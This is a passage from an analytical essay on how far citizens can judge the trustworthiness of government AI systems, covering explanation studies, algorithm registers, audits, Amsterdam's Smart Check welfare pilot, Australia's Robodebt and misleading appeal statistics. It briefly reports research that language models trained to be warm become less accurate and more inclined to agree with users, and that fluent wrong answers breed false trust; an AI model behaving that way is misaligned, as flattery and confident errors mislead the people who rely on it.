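Bayes' rule would produce the same pattern, because an assurance with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves people's beliefs, and the differences between them, unchanged. But the assurance's failure to persuade doesn't prove that participants reasoned this way. Some may have barely read the text, and the German experiment on burglary and skin cancer suggests that people can be just as unmoved by information that ought to matter.

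One Belgian participant wrote that the authorities had withheld benefits because a computer had mixed up a date between the participant and their mother. This is a recognised error, and official statements that are equally likely whether or not the system is trustworthy cannot outweigh it, however many there are.

The ethical assurance did contain one fairly useful promise, that the government could use AI to find major fraud but not citizens' minor mistakes. Anyone who received an automated demand over a €20 slip would know that the government had broken its word. An agency that planned to pursue such slips would be taking a risk by making this promise, so the promise is some evidence that it has no such plan. A general pledge to act in citizens' interests provides no similar evidence, because hardly anyone could prove that an agency had broken it.

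Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, surveyed representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, most of which involved serious risks. A strong majority in every country preferred a human to an algorithm. Briefly describing the human's expertise increased that majority by 3 percentage points, while briefly describing the data behind the algorithm reduced it by 11. When people received both descriptions, the majority fell by 8 points.

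Those 11 points may or may not have been deserved. The Dutch tax office could have truthfully summarized the data behind its childcare model without mentioning nationality. People who had no idea how an algorithm works were right to learn something from such a summary, since an algorithm based on relevant records is probably better than one based on nothing. But the summary doesn't help them tell a good data-driven system from a bad one.

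How strongly an accuracy figure supports trust in a system depends on how the agency obtained it. Information about a system's accuracy can make people rely on it more, according to a summary of earlier research in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025). Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, explain that a test on known cases predicts later performance only under certain conditions, such as a large enough test and new cases that resemble the old ones. An agency could honestly report 98% accuracy on last year's cases and get only 90% right after parliament changes the rules. An overall figure of 98% could also be true even if the agency was wrong in 21% of cases involving a minority.

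A friendly or fluent reply is weaker evidence still. A well-written letter from an official used to be modest evidence that somebody had read the file, because writing it took time and some knowledge of the case. A language model can write an equally good letter without getting the case right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that false answers often have the same tone and fluency as correct ones. It also cites evidence that training models to be warm and satisfying can make them less accurate and more inclined to agree with the user. Earlier work found that people were fairly sensitive to whether a model's answers were consistent but less sensitive to whether they were correct, and a model can be consistently wrong.

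### Explanations that reassure

Explanations of decisions have usually raised trust more than ethics statements have. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested explanations in two imaginary cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the algorithm's decision affected trust more than making the algorithm accessible did, and part of the gain extended to the human decision-maker. But the effects were not robust across the two cases. FORRT's entry on the study in its database of replications lists one repeat, by Fang and colleagues in 2025, with a mixed result. Explanations raised trust again, but this time access to the algorithm also had an effect.

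*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports two experiments with a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to advise the public. In the first, with 717 people, some participants received an explanation of the procedure, of the reasons for the advice, or of both. Any explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the advice. After the second experiment, with 1,005 people, the researchers suggested that citizens may respond to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. If so, an empty explanation would raise trust about as much as a good one, without giving people a reason for that trust.

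Unlike some other studies, *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (2025) found no apparent effect of explainability on trust among 1,921 people in 20 countries. Participants with a better understanding of statistics trusted algorithms less when the stakes were high, and more when the stakes were low and the algorithm was familiar. This seems sensible. The participants were 26 years old on average, so they hardly represent the public.

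These studies measured how much people trusted algorithms. To learn whether explanations help people catch errors, a researcher has to show them right and wrong answers and see which they accept. Palod and colleagues did this with difficult science and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Their participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems. Each saw eight answers from a language model, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

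| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The answer and the model's full working | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| The answer and a summary of the working | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues call the ordinary explanations "persuasive but not informative". This is too harsh, because in their data every explanation raised acceptance of correct answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. A participant's feeling that an answer was right can be treated as evidence that it was. With the answer alone, the likelihood ratio of this evidence was 60.4/54.2, or 1.11. A one-sided argument raised the ratio to 1.28, and arguments on both sides raised it to 1.44. All three ratios are weak, since even the highest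 would raise a 50% chance that an answer is right to only 59%.

The differences between the explanations are also uncertain. Each version's 25 participants judged about 100 wrong answers in total, so the gap between 58.0% and 46.9% could fairly easily be due to chance.

The participants were poor judges of whether they had been helped. They most often rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. When they found the model's full working helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 67% judged correctly when they found it unhelpful. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes another experiment with a similar result, in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence instead of considering their content. When the AI was wrong, those people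 did best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

Officials can make mistakes too. Janssen (2020) concluded from an experiment on government decisions that being able to understand and trace a decision is not enough to prevent them.

People do better when they can see the evidence behind an explanation. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Participants could open the documents behind each verdict with one click, and they overwhelmingly named these documents as the most useful information they had. They consulted the documents less when the AI also gave a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed thin or flawed.

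How easily people can reach the evidence probably matters a great deal. In earlier research that Warren and colleagues cite, people who received links to outside sources opened at least one only 22 to 28% of the time. A government chatbot that cites sources for every answer makes checking possible, but most users may never check.

### Explanations that a citizen can check

A claimant has an advantage over people judging exam answers, because she knows her own life. She can learn from an explanation if she can compare it with the law and her own records.

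Suppose households with an income below €20,000 are legally entitled to a heating grant, and the office refuses a woman's application. Its letter could say that its system analysed her circumstances and found that she did not meet the criteria. The office could send that letter to anyone it refused, rightly or wrongly. A more specific letter could say that the office counted €18,500 in wages and €2,400 in interest, and cite the sections of the law that set the limit and treat interest as income. She can then look for the €2,400 in her bank statements. If the interest belongs to another woman with the same name, she has found the error and can prove it.

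The second letter also makes her other decisions stronger evidence. If letters like the first let her recognise one error in ten, ten decisions without a recognised error leave her at 52%, as before. The same record takes her to 68% if letters like the second let her recognise nine errors in ten.

To contest a decision, a citizen needs to know the legal rule as well as the facts. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), on AI in the public sector, argues that people need a justification for a result as well as a description of how the system produced it. If she knows only that the office counted €2,400 in interest, she can check the amount but not whether the office was entitled to count it.

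Most technical research has concentrated on a different kind of explanation, the counterfactual, which describes a change that would have reversed the result, such as "you would have received the grant if your income had been €1,000 lower". This is easy to understand and may help her plan for next year. But it is calculated from the office's figures without checking them, so she could read it without learning about the other woman's interest.

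Counterfactuals also let the agency choose which explanation to give. Huang and Grote describe a job applicant rejected by a model that would have accepted him if he had one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. An employer that wanted to avoid trouble could mention only the experience, and the applicant would go away to get more. Philosophers call this "explanation hacking".

Demanding every relevant counterfactual is impractical because there can be too many. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accept her if she were a white man, so someone looking for discrimination has to test combinations of characteristics. Three characteristics with two values each allow 7 possible changes, and ten allow 1,023. Huang and Grote would instead let people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions,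 so that the agency no longer chooses which ones get an answer.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, are more sceptical of standard explanations. If a tiny change in a woman's income would reverse the decision about her, the model may be wrong about someone with a similar income, but it could still be right about her. They set out three kinds of evidence that should lead an agency, by its own standards, to reverse a decision.

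One reason to contest a decision is that it used wrong data about the person and the correct data would change the result. People often can't see such errors because they usually know only the information they entered themselves, so Freiesleben and colleagues want agencies to show them everything the system used. Another reason is that the system never considered a relevant fact. A student flagged for cheating by software might have dated drafts of her essay, and a jobseeker who missed an appointment might have a hospital letter.

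The last kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about one person. Suppose 100 such models assess the same application, and 70 reject it while 30 approve it. Whichever answer the facts support, at least 30 of the models are wrong. Unless the agency has a good reason to prefer its own model, there is at least a 30% chance that it has made the wrong decision. That number would be useful to a claimant, but she can't calculate it herself. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European data protection law already gives people some rights to all three kinds of evidence.

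Citizens can also learn from an agency's refusal to be specific. A competent office could usually have told the Dutch parents which documents were missing, so a bad office was more likely to stay silent.

Even a complete and accurate explanation of one family's childcare allowance would not have shown whether a Dutch family with the same contract would have faced the same check. Parents could not have found this out from their own records either.

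## Registers, audits, appeals and courts as public evidence

An outsider who could compare thousands of families' files might have answered the question that the Dutch parents could not. Registers, audits, published trials, appeals and court cases each give the public part of that wider view. They are evidence that a service is trustworthy only if they would look different for a bad service. That is less likely when the agency decides what goes into them.

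### Registers of algorithms

A register is a public list in which agencies describe the algorithms they use, including what each one is for, what data it needs and who makes the final decision. Its main use is to show that a system exists, since journalists and councillors can't ask about one they have never heard of. It seldom shows how well the system works.

Britain introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021, a year after an algorithm for estimating school exam grades had favoured pupils at private schools. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes a template with a plain summary for the public and a detailed part for experts. In 2025, the standard became mandatory for central departments and many of their attached public bodies. According to *Designing transparency for government AI*, departments met a target to publish a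 record of every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025, and 125 records had been published by April 2026. But the departments decided which tools to list, and the target did not cover the attached bodies.

The Dutch register is much larger. Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) counted 1,450 algorithm descriptions on 5 June 2026, 40% more than in July 2025, and 513 participating organisations. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions and Utrecht 45. Dordrecht had joined without publishing any, and Amstelveen had not joined. A resident of Dordrecht or Amstelveen can't tell whether her municipality uses no algorithms or has not reported them.

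The number of entries in the register means little unless we know how many there should be. The best estimate comes from the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024). The Court, which audits the Dutch central government, asked 70 public organisations about their AI, and they reported 433 systems that they were using or had used. Only 5% were in the register. This gap is less serious than it sounds, because 167 of the systems were experiments and about two thirds of the total mainly served internal work.

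Dutch members of parliament complained that the register was filling too slowly, and ministries promised to add their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, according to a letter published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's official publisher. In another letter, the finance ministry reported that the tax administration had dealt with 39 of the 84 algorithms on its list, adding 35 entries to the register. The benefits department, which had run the childcare model, was to follow in 2026.

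An agency can meet a register's requirements and still tell the public very little. Australia has required its agencies to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) found that many were hard to find or uninformative. Agencies also have a reason to register their harmless systems first, since entries attract questions. Amsterdam's register has 69 entries and Dordrecht's has none, which probably means that Amsterdam is more open, but it also gives reporters far more to criticise in Amsterdam.

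### What auditors find

Auditors can examine data, contracts and access records that an agency does not publish. In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit drew up basic requirements for government algorithms, covering management, data, privacy and computer security. It then applied them to nine algorithms (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022).

Three of the nine algorithms passed the Court's audit, including one that helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive. The police did not check for bias in their system for predicting where crime would happen. The office responsible for identity data could not independently verify that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly, and the Court warned that this could lead to discrimination. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

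The minister responsible for digital government promised to deal with the problems. The Court called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying, because they seemed to conflict with the minister's intentions. It also warned that switching an algorithm off has drawbacks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

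Nine algorithms are too few to estimate what share of all government algorithms would pass. Even if the Court had chosen the nine at random, three passes would be consistent with a government-wide pass rate anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

A system can also do well in this kind of audit without anyone knowing how often it is right. The Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) examined iTrechter, a police program that searches data from number-plate cameras and other sensors for behaviour linked to crime. Its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026) covers 48 risks and concludes that the police controlled most of them fully or partly. A public prosecutor has to approve each search profile in advance, and a profile expires after a year at most. But the police had never carried out the privacy assessment that the law requires. They also did not track what the program's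 alerts led to, so nobody could calculate how many alerts officers had followed up or how many of those had been useful.

The Dutch Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) also found that in 2024 organisations did not know whether 35% of the AI systems they were using met expectations, in some cases because nobody had set any goals. For more than half of their systems, they had not weighed the risks against the benefits. Yet they reported that 82 of the 141 systems they had abandoned had performed as well as expected or better. In its *Verantwoordingsonderzoek BHO*, the Court asks for improvements to an algorithm that customs officers use for export checks, and finds it hard to establish how much the checks achieve.

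An audit of this kind is good evidence of how carefully an agency manages its algorithms, but weaker evidence of how accurate or fair their decisions are. To judge fairness, auditors also need an agreed standard. TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) announced a practical guideline for public bodies, published by the Dutch standards institute. The guideline came too late for Amsterdam, which had to choose its own definition of fairness.

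### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A pilot is a limited trial on real cases, and its results show what a system did rather than what its designers expected. In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a system to decide which welfare applications the city's investigators should examine. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more applications with errors and avoid discrimination.

Smart Check scored applications using 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

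Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by a group of investigative journalists, shows how much the verdict on fairness depended on the measure. These are the results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
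| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants whom it had flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The figures imply that human investigators had found about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones worth investigating. When groups differ like this, making an imperfect model equal on one measure generally makes it unequal on others. An agency could therefore publish one accurate figure that makes its system look fair and omit three that don't.

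Amsterdam chose the second measure, so that each group would bear an equal share of wrongful investigations. By that measure, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

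The data scientists then gave less weight in training to past cases in which non-Western applicants had made serious errors, and more weight to similar cases with Western applicants. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants nearly disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that the change could leave other groups, such as women with a migration background, unprotected.

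In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications with problems. In November 2023 the city official responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

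The change in direction may be partly due to chance. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 of the 800 women. A gap of 18 people could fairly easily arise by chance. The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but the city had no good evidence that the model was fair or useful, and more testing would have been on people who needed the money.

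An agency could also use a pilot to make a system look better than it is, by choosing easy cases, picking the measure of success afterwards or publishing only good results. Amsterdam made this harder by giving journalists the code and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented it from handing over individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned the totals. This required some trust in the city, which could not exactly reproduce all of its own earlier results. By contrast, Rotterdam said it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups more often, and the French family benefits agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

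The public Algorithm Register is far less informative about the same system. Its entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists Smart Check as out of use but still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and selects cases better than staff. The entry omits the pilot's results, which contradicted these claims, even though the city last changed it in September 2025, nearly two years after stopping the project.

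Amsterdam's decision to end the pilot is good evidence that it acts on bad results, because a city that cared only about appearances could have continued the pilot or kept quiet about the results. The decision is not evidence that the remaining service is fair, since applications went back to the caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured, and the city has repeatedly postponed a report it promised on that bias.

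### Notice, explanation and appeal

Rights to notice, explanation and appeal let the people affected gather evidence themselves. A person who receives notice learns that an AI system helped decide her case. She can then check the explanation she is given and appeal to someone who can overrule the agency.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI that public bodies use to judge entitlement to essential benefits as high-risk, with some exceptions for minor supporting tasks. A public body must assess such a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and must register its use in an EU database. It must also tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Anyone whom a decision significantly harms can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. They can also complain to a supervisory authority if they think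 somebody has broken the Act, but their right to appeal against the decision itself comes mainly from national law.

The Act's ban on certain uses of AI has applied since 2 February 2025. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties and gave authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring systems already in use into compliance. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for systems of this kind to as late as 2 December 2027. A benefits agency may therefore owe claimants these protections later than the original dates.

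An agency could respect all of these rights on paper while putting the notice at the bottom of a long letter, giving everyone the same vague explanation, and answering appeals after a claimant's rent is due. It might also classify a system as low-risk so that fewer duties apply. Ewout Irrgang, vice-president of the Netherlands Court of Audit, pointed out that public bodies have an incentive to do this because they assess the risks themselves.

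The Max Planck Society reports that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised trust in AI among people who depend on benefits, and did not overcome their basic objection to it. Their reaction is reasonable if they doubt that they could appeal in time or that anyone would listen.

### Why appeal figures mislead

Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 applications in a year. 200 applicants appeal, and the appeal body overturns 120 of those refusals. A critic could say the agency was wrong 60% of the time, while its press office could say only 1.2% of its refusals were overturned.

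Neither figure is the error rate, because nobody appealed against the other 9,800 refusals. If all of those were correct, the agency made 120 errors, or 1.2%. If all were wrong, it made 9,920, or 99.2%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the appeal figures alone can't narrow the range, even if the appeal body never makes a mistake.

Changes over time are no easier to interpret. If the agency introduces a fee and appeals fall from 200, with 120 successes, to 50, with 40 successes, it can announce that overturned decisions have dropped by two thirds. A critic can reply that the success rate has risen from 60% to 80%. The quality of the agency's decisions may not have changed, and the fee may have deterred all but the most confident people from appealing.

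A random sample solves most of this problem. The agency draws 400 of the 10,000 refusals by lot, and experienced staff decide them again without seeing the original reasoning. Suppose they find that 20, or 5%, were wrong. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is:

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) = 0.021, or about 2 percentage points

The true error rate is therefore probably between 3% and 7%. The best estimate is 500 wrong refusals, of which appeals corrected 120 and 380 remain in place. If each review takes two hours, the whole audit takes 800 hours, or about half a year's work for one official.

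The margin of error accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled. If reviewers misunderstand the law in the same way as the original staff, they will approve the same mistakes. A sample of refusals also misses wrong payments and people who never applied. Estimating the error rate for a small minority still requires a separate sample. With 400 minority cases and an error rate of 21%, the margin would be about 4 percentage points.

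Random checks matter even more for risk scores. If officials investigate only the people whom a model flags, they will find errors only among those people, and the model will seem to have flagged the right ones. Checking some unflagged people at random shows what the model misses. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, covers the subject in part of a chapter of its *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024). Random checks burden people who have done nothing wrong, so an agency should keep the checks short and continue payments during them.

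### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency ran a scheme known as Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits. It compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If someone did not explain a difference, the software could spread the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights and treat the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in six months of full-time work, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next six months. She truthfully reports no income in those 13 fortnights and receives $500 in each. The software averages her earnings over the whole year, which gives $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200, the software calculates that she was entitled to only $100 a fortnight. It then generates a debt of 13 × $400, or $5,200, although she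 owes nothing.

The benefit depended on what people earned each fortnight, which a yearly average does not show. The scheme in effect left people to disprove their debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

Some people who appealed won. From early 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. But the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions on benefits. The department could have challenged them at a higher level, where decisions were public, but it accepted the losses and kept using averaging against other people.

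The public had some evidence from early 2017, when a volunteer campaign called #NotMyDebt began publishing people's accounts of false debts. But readers could not tell whether these were rare mistakes or a fault in the whole scheme, and the rulings that would have shown which were not public. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated that year and criticised how the agency treated people, but did not expose the scheme as unlawful. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, later found that the responsible departments had misled the Ombudsman's office.

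The Robodebt scheme collapsed after people challenged it in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded in Deanna Amato's case that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The judge who approved the settlement of a later class action found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The settlement included A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. In its July 2023 report, the royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

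Robodebt shows how an agency can obey rulings in individual cases while continuing to act unlawfully against everyone else. An agency could lose 100 appeals over the same fault, cancel those 100 debts and keep collecting 400,000 others without the public learning of the fault. The courts eventually gave the clearest verdict, but too late for a claimant in 2017 to rely on it. Publishing each type of ruling without names, along with the number of other people it affects, would have let her see the problem more than two years before that verdict.

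### What an agency would have to publish

An agency would have to publish at least four kinds of figures for outsiders to judge its service. Each can mislead if the agency controls how the figure is produced.

| Figure | What outsiders could learn | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates from random samples, with sample sizes | How often decisions are wrong, including those nobody appeals | Reviewers who see the original answer may defer to it |
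| Results by group | Whether errors, checks and delays fall mainly on some people | The agency may choose the measure on which it looks fairest |
| Override rates, and how often the overrides were right | Whether officials really review the AI's output | A low rate could mean accurate software or inattentive staff |
| Corrections made | How many people got their money back, and how long it took | The agency may count only people who complained |

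An agency could prevent much of this selective reporting by setting its definitions and publication dates in advance. If it has promised results by group every March and publishes none, people may suspect that the results were poor. An outside body could draw the samples so that the agency can't leave out difficult cases.

Corrections are the easiest of the four to overlook. Suppose one agency finds 500 errors and repays all 500 people within a month, while another finds 300 and repays only the 30 who complained. The second found fewer errors, but it leaves 270 people without money it knows it owes them.

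### Do auditors only move the problem?

A sceptic could object that a citizen who can't judge a model can't judge an auditor either. If she has to trust the Court of Audit in order to trust the tax office, she seems no better off than before.

In practice, a citizen can judge an auditor more easily than an AI system. She can find out who appoints and pays the auditor's members, whether it can demand documents, and whether it has ever published something the government disliked. She should also check that it has both passed and failed systems, because an auditor that always gives the same verdict provides no evidence about any of them. The Netherlands Court of Audit failed six of the nine algorithms it audited and publicly criticised the police. If she thinks a system is 50% likely to be good, a pass from an auditor that passes 80% of good systems and 20% of bad ones would raise her confidence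 to 80%.

Independent reviewers need access to the facts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was independent in 2017, but the departments it was investigating controlled much of what it saw. Amsterdam's data protection officer, the city's Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved Smart Check before the pilot. They may have been right about the plans they examined, but none of them could know how the model would treat applicants in 2023.

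That also limits how much people can rely on safety labels. In *Should citizens trust government AI without transparency?*, Eitel-Porter compares AI with electrical appliances, which people trust because an independent body has certified them. He hopes that accredited assurance firms will offer a similar mark for AI, and in September 2025 the British government published a plan to develop such firms. But a certified appliance works much the same in every home, while Smart Check's bias changed direction between two sets of applicants, so a mark for AI would need an expiry date and regular tests on recent cases.

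The objection is still partly right. Someone has to audit the auditors, and eventually the public has to trust a body that nobody has fully checked. But a dishonest agency would now have to deceive or control several bodies instead of one. This is much harder only if a court, an auditor and a newspaper can each obtain the evidence separately, rather than depending on the same briefing from the agency.

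### If most people never read an audit

Most citizens will never open an audit report or a register, but they can still respond to what it contains if journalists, ombudsmen and advocates read it for them, as happened with Smart Check. Amsterdam gave Lighthouse the material on request, whereas in other investigations Lighthouse had fought for more than a year to get similar material.

Registers, audits, appeals and court rulings can justify trust only if bad news reaches the public as reliably as good news. Suppose a woman thinks her benefits system is equally likely to be good or bad, and that nobody reports a scandal about a good one. If she would hear about a bad system 80% of the time, hearing nothing should raise her confidence that hers is good to 83%. If she would hear about it only 10% of the time, hearing nothing should raise her confidence to just 53%. During Robodebt, unfavourable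 rulings stayed unpublished, so people could infer very little from not hearing of one.

Good performance can also go unreported. The OECD's database of AI incidents covered by the media recorded 599 in January 2026, of which 115 concerned government, security or defence. Newspapers are unlikely to report that a housing office correctly decided 98% of last month's claims. Someone who learns about government AI only from coverage of incidents could come to distrust every system, including those that work well. It would help if agencies published their results on fixed dates, because reporters could then compare agencies instead of waiting for something to go wrong.

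Advocates bring their own views too. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, opposed Smart Check after several meetings with the city. Its members argued that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and they persuaded the city to use fewer facts about applicants and drop age. The pilot later supported their fear of bias. But Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had distrusted the system from the start, and the pilot's manager doubted that its members would have approved any version. They also considered the existing process discriminatory, and the city's test of its caseworkers did find bias. A resident could reasonably take the council's warnings seriously and still wait for the pilot's results.

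### Does disclosure improve the match?

A register could raise trust in good and bad services alike without helping people tell which ones deserve it. Publishing error rates could help people tell good services from bad ones, even if it lowers average trust. Suppose people rate their trust in a good service and a bad one at 50 out of 100 each. If the error rates raise trust in the good service to 60 and lower trust in the bad one to 30, average trust falls to 45.

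Surveys mostly measure only the level of trust. Eitel-Porter cites a British survey in which 59% of people were concerned about AI that assesses eligibility for welfare, up from 44% two years earlier. The survey can't show whether this was unwarranted distrust or a sensible response to what people had learned. The OECD found that about three in ten people who felt able to explain AI to others had very positive expectations of government AI, compared with about one in ten of those least familiar with AI. But knowing more about AI in general doesn't mean they could tell which service was better. The OECD expects that greater awareness of government AI could make people either more positive or more worried.

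Experiments are more informative about how disclosure affects trust. Large differences in accuracy hardly changed support in the German experiment on burglary and skin cancer, but in the British experiment on taxes, welfare and bail, trust fell clearly when people read about specific faults. Disclosure may therefore bring public trust closer to what is warranted when people understand what the information means for them.

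So the form of disclosure probably matters a lot. A benefits office could write that its refusals are "95% accurate", or that it wrongly refused about 500 people last year and 380 of them still haven't received their money. Both could describe the same sample, but the second gives someone with a refusal letter a clearer reason to check it. An agency could test this by randomly including one statement or the other in its letters for two benefits, one with a low error rate and the other with a high one. If the second statement worked, appeals would rise mainly for the benefit with more errors, and mainly among people who had been wrongly refused.
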